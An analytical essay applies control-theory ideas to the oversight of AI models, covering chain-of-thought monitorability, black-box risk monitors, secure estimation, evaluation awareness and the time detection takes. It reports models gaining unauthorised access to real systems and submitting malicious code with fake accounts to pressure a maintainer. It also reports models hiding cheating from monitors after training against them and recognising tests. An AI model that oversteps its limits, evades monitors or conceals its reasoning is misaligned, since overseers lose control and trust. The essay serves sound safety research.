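| Flights that end with a position error below 10 m | about 60% | about 90% |
| Mean final position error, all flights | 274 m | 12 m |
| Mean final position error, without lost flights | 22 m | 12 m |
| Median final position error, without lost flights | 3.85 m | 1.29 m |
| Task reward at the 80th percentile | 80.1 | 79.1 |
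| Training episodes | 2,507 | 6,115 |

With the task-only network, the observer lost the aircraft in 31.8% of flights, meaning that its estimate left a one-kilometre region around the target. Those flights dominate the mean of 274 metres. For a fairer comparison, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird removed them but kept all the flights of the other network, where such failures were rare. The other network still did better by a wide margin.

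Task performance fell by about 1%, though training needed almost five times as many simulation steps. The improved network did not fly in an obviously different way. In an example flight, it also followed a rough circle centred slightly east of the target. An approximate version of Kalman's rank test showed that, at each moment, one direction in the state space was hidden. That direction apparently changed along the path, so about 50 seconds of commands, or two circuits, carried information about the whole state.

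The observer's error margins were too narrow. If a filter's margins are right, the true value should lie within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time. In the example flights, the true position fell within that range about a third of the time with the improved network and 21 to 26% of the time with the other. An overseer who relied on the stated margins would have trusted both networks' estimates too much.

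The method also needs the true state during training, because the reward depends on how far the estimate is from it. A simulator supplies an aircraft's position at every step, but nobody can supply a language model's intentions in the same way.

### Estimating the risk of a black box

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that has access only to what an AI system receives and does, not to its weights, policy or internal state. From this record, the monitor estimates three slowly changing hidden variables, which represent the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. A fourth, faster variable tracks the current interaction. The monitor can respond through an interface that changes the system's components, for instance by disabling a data source.

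The paper's worked example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, the assistant replies that no special review is needed. The monitor had assigned a probability of only 4% to a confident answer without sources, so its surprise, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 3.2, above the alarm threshold of 2.5. The monitor then rates data risk at 97.7%, hardware risk at 1.1% and model risk at 3.6%. In response, it disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It predicts that these changes will lower the data risk rating to 2%.

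Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration, and they have not yet tested *CENTRY* on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. They prove many theorems about it, but the results depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, they prove that the ratings converge to the true risks if the estimates of the hidden variables converge to their true values and other conditions hold. But an overseer would want to know whether those estimates do converge, which the theorem assumes.

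An aircraft has a position whether or not anyone estimates it, but "data risk" depends more on how the designers draw the boundaries between types of risk. Banerjee and Raju call their three-part division of risk a working allocation, and say that behaviour alone may not identify the parts uniquely. To give the variables a meaning outside the model, they propose training the monitor on a database of past cases with evidence about their causes, such as one where odd answers stopped after somebody disabled a particular source.

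Another of their theorems gives a condition for telling the components apart, similar to Kalman's rank test. Each hidden variable must affect the outputs in a way that no combination of the others can reproduce. Suppose that one unit of data risk and one unit of model risk each raise the share of overconfident answers by 10 percentage points and have no other effect. A rise of 20 points could then come from two units of either or one of each. The monitor would still split the rise between them, in a proportion determined by its starting assumptions. A second output that responds only to data risk, such as citations of poor sources, would allow the monitor to tell the two apart.

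Even when each cause leaves a separate trace, finding the right one takes data. If a change shifts the outputs by as much as the noise in one observation, then by their formula about 40 independent observations are enough to guarantee 95% reliability in choosing between two candidate causes. Successive actions by an AI agent are seldom independent, so the number needed would probably be higher.

Banerjee and Raju sensibly suggest degrading one component on purpose and checking that its rating rises while the others stay the same. This result would show that the ratings track something real, at least for the kinds of damage tested.

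A monitor can also raise an alarm without naming a cause. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) compared the evidence an agent retrieved at each step with the evidence its current reasoning state implied, and averaged the squared mismatch over three steps. The monitor raised an alarm when this average exceeded its 95th percentile under normal conditions. In tests on questions that require several searches, the alarm reliably sounded before the task failed. This method uses the agent's internal state as well as its behaviour, and Or points out that a stable agent need not be correct. An agent that had misbehaved in the same way since the monitor was calibrated would cause no mismatch.

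### Chain of thought as an output

A language model's chain of thought usually contains more information than its actions. An observer with the complete text and the weights already has the model's state in the formal sense, so the practical difficulty is identifying the property that matters, such as a plan to cheat, from the text.

In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, explained in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why it may often be possible to estimate a model's hidden state from the text it writes. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a late layer's results can return to the early layers only as tokens. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the model has layers must therefore go through the written text, so the model has to write down intermediate steps on hard enough tasks.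 On easier tasks it may write them down only because it tends to, and planning something harmful might not require much reasoning. The paper calls this opportunity for monitoring fragile, because training could teach models to conceal their reasoning and new designs could move it out of the text.

Early measurements gave mixed evidence on how much a model's chain of thought reveals about its behaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read its chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating they tested for, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. But Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models often didn't mention hints that had influenced them. When a hint inserted into a multiple-choice question changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the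 time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

These results measure two different properties, faithfulness and monitorability. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reports what led to the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect the behaviour of interest. It can be monitorable without being faithful, since a model could leave out most of its reasons and still write the one sentence that reveals its plan. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues mainly that each property needs its own evidence. An overseer mainly needs monitorability to catch cheating, but needs faithfulness to learn why a model refused a loan application.

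OpenAI turned monitorability into a quantity that developers can track. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, used three kinds of test:

- change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the model;
- give the model a problem with several known solutions and see whether the monitor can tell which one it used;
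- see whether the monitor can tell that the final result has some property, such as a deliberate flaw.

The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores zero. Most of the leading models tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce the score. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

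Models have been bad at censoring their own reasoning, which is a reason for cautious optimism. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could, for example, reason about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in its chain of thought 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. A model that can't avoid one word on request would probably find it hard to hide a plan throughout a long calculation. The result is weaker evidence about concealment that models learn in training without being instructed to conceal anything.

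Training can do that. When Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that the monitor did not flag, the model eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training can lead to concealment even when rewards depend only on the outputs. In the bug-fixing example, such training would lower the 40% towards 5% while the monitor's model stayed the same.

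Rewarding a model when the monitor correctly identifies what it did would have the opposite effect, as the additional reward did for the aircraft. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses further training to make language models' chains of thought easier to monitor. How useful this training is for catching real deception will depend on how well cases with known answers represent those with unknown answers. Probes face the same difficulty.

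Chains of thought may also be revealing less of models' reasoning, as OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra suggested. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September 2026 report in *Fortune* that safety experts feared Astra's reported new architecture would make models harder to control. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines one design that raises this concern. A looped model runs its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can take more consecutive steps without putting any of them into words. This weakens the argument that a fixed number of layers limits how much a model can reason without writing it down, and it makes old monitorability scores a poor guide to new designs.

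### Separating goals from errors

Some hidden properties stay ambiguous even if an overseer knows what an agent would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this for goals in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into actions, possibly with mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

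Suppose an agent deletes its log files whenever it can. It may want them gone and plan well. It may want to keep them but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what it wants. Or it may have no goal and delete files by fixed habit. All three descriptions predict the same actions in every situation, so an observer can't tell which is correct by watching more of the agent's behaviour.

Scientists often deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help here, by the following argument:

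1. Take the true planner and reward function. Together they determine the policy, so a short addition to their description gives a description of the policy.
2. From the policy, another short addition gives a perfect planner whose only reward is for doing exactly what the policy does. An equally short one gives a planner that ignores rewards and simply follows the policy.
3. These artificial explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one. They may well be simpler, because the true one also has to specify which actions are mistakes.

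To infer an agent's goals, an observer has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and these can't be derived from the agent's behaviour. The ambiguity doesn't affect pure prediction, since the possible explanations all predict the same behaviour, but it matters when somebody wants to improve the agent. Better planning will stop an agent from deleting logs by mistake, but if deleting them is its goal, better planning will make it more thorough.

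### Recovering what an agent knows

An agent's beliefs about how the world works are easier to infer than its goals if the agent is competent and the observer sets its goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General Agents Need World Models* that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal the probability that an action will change its environment in a given way. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals whose chances of success depend on that probability.

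For example, suppose a robot's gripper succeeds with some probability that only the robot has learned. The observer offers it two goals for its next ten attempts, "at most r successes" and "more than r successes", and watches which one it pursues for different values of r. If the true probability is 0.3, a robot that always picks the likelier goal will choose "more than" when r is 2 and "at most" when r is 3. The observer can infer from that switch that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

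The theorem allows for agents that sometimes fail, as long as their success rate stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible. The bound on the error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. The proof covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see every state and get from any state to any other. The theorem gives no bound for agents that only pursue goals one step away, because they can succeed without knowing these probabilities.

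The two theorems are compatible. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an agent's goals can be inferred without assuming anything about its competence, while Richens and colleagues ask what can be inferred about the knowledge of a competent agent whose goals are given. Overseeing a language model often falls between these cases, because the model is competent at many tasks and usually, but not always, pursues the goal in its instructions.

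### When a model's answers and actions disagree

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to choose between such explanations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

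Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

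The model may have wrongly believed, while acting, that nobody real was involved. Or it may have given the harm little weight and written the justification because its task called for one. Both explanations fit the attack and the written reasoning. Correcting the belief could help distinguish them, because a mistaken model should stop attacking once it learns that its target is a real person, while one that gives the harm little weight might carry on. This test could still mislead, because a mistaken model would also carry on if it disbelieved the correction.

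The model's answer to the direct question doesn't settle the matter either, because the question changes the text in the context window. The model answered just after someone had raised the subject of harm, and it may have been in a different state when it attacked. A monitor that assumed models avoid harm they recognise would have used the wrong measurement model and underestimated the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, because a monitor reading the chain of thought finds an innocent explanation. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated.

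## Where does the comparison with a controlled machine break down?

Premise 3 treats the overseer as a controller and the AI system as the machine it controls, like a driver and a car. A car's speed doesn't depend on whether the driver looks at the speedometer, and a speedometer that is accurate today will probably still be accurate next month. But an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and training can change what a monitor's readings mean. Control theory offers partial remedies, but their assumptions are hard to check for a trained model.

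### How many false readings an estimator can correct

The estimators described so far assume that sensor readings are accurate apart from some noise. Engineers developed secure state estimation, which drops this assumption, in response to attacks on industrial systems. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) mentions a 2000 attack in Queensland, in which an attacker broke into the controllers of a sewage system and released a million litres of sewage.

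Suppose an attacker controls at most s of a linear system's p sensors and can make them report anything, while the other sensors report exactly. The estimator knows the limit s but not which sensors the attacker controls. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved that an estimator can recover the state if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2s sensors. The reason for 2s, and not just s, is as follows:

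1. Suppose that after the removal of some 2s sensors, the remaining ones can't distinguish state a from state b. Split the removed sensors into two groups of s.
2. If the true state is a, an attacker who controls the first group can make it report what it would report at b.
3. If the true state is b, an attacker who controls the second group can make it report what it would report at a.
4. In both cases the first group's readings fit b, the second group's readings fit a, and all the other readings fit both. The estimator receives the same data either way.

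Conversely, suppose two explanations fit the same readings, each with at most s corrupted sensors. Then at least p − 2s sensors are accurate under both explanations. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, it is the same under both explanations.

Suppose a car has three position sensors, one of which may be corrupted. Two read 100 metres and the third reads 140. Any one sensor is enough to determine the car's position and speed, so the system passes the test with s = 1, and the estimator can safely use the two that agree.

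If a speedometer replaces one of the position sensors, the two that remain might read 100 and 140 metres, with both readings changing at exactly the speed on the speedometer. Either position sensor could be the corrupted one. The system is still observable if any single sensor is removed, so the estimator can detect that something is wrong, but it can't determine where the car is.

Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all linear systems, an estimator can correct for corrupted sensors as long as they make up less than half of the total. No method can guarantee a correct estimate once an attacker controls half or more. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition to nonlinear systems, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) covers sensors that are also noisy.

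False readings make control harder too. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a controller can stabilize a linear system despite attacks on its sensors, an estimator can also recover the system's state despite those attacks. Premise 2 is therefore closer to the truth when readings may be false than when they are only missing. The earlier argument with two copies of a system similarly implies that if an attacker can corrupt s sensors, the system must stay detectable after any 2s sensors are removed. Otherwise, the attacker could make two diverging copies produce the same readings.

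### Do several readouts of one model count as several sensors?

An overseer of a language model might treat the model's chain of thought, a probe on its activations and a log of its actions as three sensors, and hope to correct a false reading from one of them. The theorem applies only if at most one sensor is false at a time and each sensor alone is enough to determine the property of interest, such as whether the model is pursuing a hidden goal. No one has shown that any of the three is enough alone.

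Whether that is plausible depends on what could corrupt the sensors. Three probes on the same layer should count as one sensor, because a single change in that layer's activations can shift all three. A log that a separate machine keeps and the model cannot edit is a better candidate for a second sensor.

Combining readouts reduces error less when their errors share a cause. Suppose each of three readouts is wrong 10% of the time and the overseer goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If instead a common cause makes all three wrong together in 5% of cases, and the rest of their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding more readouts with the same weakness could not bring that below 5%.

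Fawzi and colleagues also found that a system's designer can often make false readings easier to correct. In their setup, a local controller has trusted access to the full state, while a distant supervisor receives readings over links that an attacker can tamper with. If the system is controllable, the local controller can change the system's dynamics so that the supervisor can correct for the largest possible number of corrupted sensors. An AI developer could similarly run trusted programs alongside the model to record what it does. These programs would protect the record, but the model could still behave differently when it expects someone to read that record.

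### Models that recognise tests

Secure estimation assumes there is a true state that some sensors misreport. But when a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the readings of its chain of thought, activations and actions may all be accurate. Correcting sensor errors therefore cannot tell the overseer how the model behaves outside the test.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, also makes test results less informative than they look. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 realistic tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But if it recognised 800 of them and would have behaved well in those anyway, only the other 200 were informative, and the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. If it recognised 990, the rate could be as high as 26%. The developer can make this correction only if it knows how many tests the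 model recognised.

Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, and developers count these remarks. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario it has been given, such as how a grader will score its answer. OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself but necessary for getting around monitoring, and warns that models may stop writing it down as training continues. A falling count could therefore mean either that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of the ones it recognises.

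This problem has affected assessments of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

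OpenAI revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It advised interpreting that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take more risks than usual, so an overseer can't assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is.

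The nearest remedy in control theory is to choose informative inputs, which in Coron's example separated states that looked the same at rest. For a language model, the equivalent is to use tests it can't distinguish from ordinary work, or interventions such as steering its activations away from directions that seem to represent suspicion of being tested. The overseer can then compare the model's behaviour across conditions, as the rule about watched and unwatched behaviour requires. But to check that the model can't distinguish a test from real work, the overseer again depends on what the model reveals about its suspicions.

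### When training changes what a monitor measures

In the linear state estimator, the controller's input cancelled out of the equation for the estimation error, so nothing the controller did could make the estimate worse. This separation fails when a developer rewards a model for not triggering a monitor. Training then reduces the number of alarms, but the model may have either stopped misbehaving or started misbehaving in ways the monitor misses.

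Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 80% of the cheating, so it raises 80 alarms. After the model is trained against the monitor, the monitor raises only 8. The model may now cheat on 10 tasks while the monitor still catches 80%, or it may still cheat on 100 while the monitor catches only 8%. The number of alarms depends on both how often the model cheats and how much of the cheating the monitor catches, so it can't show which explanation is right. A careful manual check of 200 random tasks could, because it should find about 2 cases of cheating under the first explanation and about 20 under the second.

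Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed the second outcome in 2025, and later researchers found that it can occur even when rewards depend only on outputs. Developers therefore need to know how much pressure training has put on the signals they monitor. Anthropic discussed this for its own models in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the models' chain of thought has had quite a lot of exposure to grading.

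OpenAI writes in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. These results show that a model can break fewer rules in tests while the monitor becomes less dependable, though they don't show that training pressure caused the weakness.

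Developers can keep some monitors and tests out of training and use them only to check the result. OpenAI's revised system card specifies which alignment tests the company built after training. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more doubtful about companies' benchmarks in general, because it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game them.

Even a test that plays no part in training can lose its value if a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose ten candidate models all have the same serious fault, and the test has a 20% chance of missing it in each. If the misses are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one model passes. A developer who keeps training new versions until one passes will probably release a faulty model with a clean result. Reporting how many versions failed would let outsiders allow for this.

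### Detection has to be faster than harm

Detectability guarantees only that the estimation error eventually disappears. If the error halves every hour, it takes six hours to fall from 64 to 1, which is too late if the damage happens within two. An overseer therefore needs a condition that involves time:

time to detect + time to intervene < time until the harm is irreversible

Diagnosability sets a limit on how many events can pass before an observer is certain of a fault, but it does not account for the time needed to respond.

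Suppose a company reviews its agents' logs once an hour. A review takes 5 minutes, and a member of staff needs another 10 to stop an agent. If an agent starts to misbehave just after a review has begun, up to 75 minutes can pass before anyone stops it. This is fast enough for some harms and much too slow for others:

- A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment for 24 hours, so the company has plenty of time.
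- An agent that deletes 30 backups at 2 minutes each finishes in an hour, 15 minutes too early. With a review every half hour, the company would stop it within 45 minutes and save about a quarter of the backups.
- An agent that emails customer data to a stranger does irreversible harm within a second, and no review after the event can prevent it.

The company could check each email before it leaves, as the supervisors of discrete-event systems do with events. It could also hold outgoing messages for 90 minutes to give the existing reviews time to work. The hold lengthens the time until harm instead of shortening the time to detect it. The delay may be acceptable for a weekly report but not for customer support.

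Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and it distinguishes monitoring after an action from interventions that can block one, such as isolated computing environments, code reviews and classifiers.

Detection can take far longer than an hour. One of the four incidents Anthropic disclosed took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of test runs with internet access, and Anthropic discovered them while preparing transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

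Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The reviewer almost had to be an AI, since a person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 17 years without a break. But the reviewer was a Claude model and might accept bad justifications that other Claude models wrote, so its errors may not be independent of theirs.

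The time condition also becomes harder to meet as models improve. An agent that works ten times as fast deletes the 30 backups in 6 minutes instead of 60, while the reviews stay the same. The overseer also has to know the fastest route to harm, and a more capable model may find one that nobody has considered.

### When the model itself changes

A state estimator relies on a model of the system it tracks, and developers often update AI systems. After an update, a monitor can keep running normally even though its estimates have become worthless.

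Suppose a probe's scores for honest conversations average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for deceptive ones average 4 with the same spread. With a threshold of 2, the probe flags 97.7% of deceptive conversations and 2.3% of honest ones. An update then rotates the direction that represents deception by 60 degrees. Deceptive conversations now average only 2 along the old direction, so the probe flags half of them, while still flagging 2.3% of honest ones. Because almost all ordinary conversations are honest, the total number of alarms hardly changes, and the developer would not notice the problem in daily use.

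Developers can repeat the original test on 100 known cases of deception after every update. This would reveal the problem at once, since the probe would catch about 50 instead of 98. However, the test cases can also become outdated, because a newer model may deceive in ways they don't represent.

Some alignment researchers want to make repeated measurement and correction the basis of alignment, especially for models that keep learning or help to build their successors. They argue that developers should test such a model regularly, measure how far it has moved from the intended behaviour, and use further training to bring it back, because nobody could get its values exactly right at the start and rely on them to stay right. Feedback control doesn't need a perfect starting point or a detailed model of the system, and a simple controller such as a thermostat can often regulate a complicated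 system. Developers also have an advantage over most engineers because they can pause training while they run tests.

A toy example shows how much this could achieve. Let e be the distance between a model's behaviour and the target, and suppose each round of training multiplies e by 1.2 and also shifts it by up to 0.1. Without corrections, even a small e grows without limit, as x₁ did. If the developer measures e after each round and adds −1.2 times that value during the next round, e never exceeds 0.1 after the first correction.

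The same example also shows what can go wrong:

- If the test reads 1 too low, the corrections hold e near 1.2 while the test reports about 0.2.
- If training has taught the model to get a perfect score whatever e is, the developer makes no corrections and e grows as before.
- If each correction relies on the previous round's test, the model swings from one side of the target to the other, and the swings grow by about 10% per round. A gentler correction of −0.4 times the result would still work.

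Pausing until the results arrive would solve the delay problem. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Measurement errors are harder to fix. This kind of feedback would need to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for doing so. A single number for the distance from the target is also a large simplification, because people disagree about the target and a model can depart from it in many ways at once.

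Feedback also works only if the early errors are survivable. A thermostat can let a room get slightly too cold and then correct it, but a developer may not get a chance to correct the error after a model has leaked its own weights. For such harms, continuing correction must also meet the time condition.

### What would make hidden behaviour harmless?

In a detectable linear system, whatever the outputs don't reveal dies away by itself. Similarly, what overseers can't observe in an AI model could turn out not to cause serious harm. The model might be unable to do serious harm unnoticed. It might have no tendency to do harm, even in untested situations. Or safeguards might stop the harm whatever the model's tendencies.

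Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used all of these arguments. It claimed that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have undiscovered severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. But if a model did have such misalignment, the report considered it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

METR examined this part of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher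 risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A model's limited capability is a legitimate reason to think that its hidden behaviour is harmless, even if the overseer doesn't know what the model intends, just as the controller of x₁ didn't need to know x₂. But that reason may not hold for the next model. In a linear system, a small rise in one eigenvalue can turn a hidden part that decays into one that grows, and the change doesn't show in the outputs.

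AI capabilities are changing quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

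A record without serious incidents also gives only limited support. In its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use without a major incident. Nobody had yet discovered that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January. METR's statement was accurate, since this happened during a test and not in public use, but the case shows how long a serious event can go unnoticed.

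Limits on what a model can reach don't depend on its intentions and depend less on its abilities. An agent with no connection to the internet can't send data to a stranger, whatever its activations contain. An overseer who relies on such a limit has to verify that it is in place, which is usually much easier than interpreting activations. In Anthropic's four incidents, there was supposed to be no internet connection, and for months nobody noticed that there was one.
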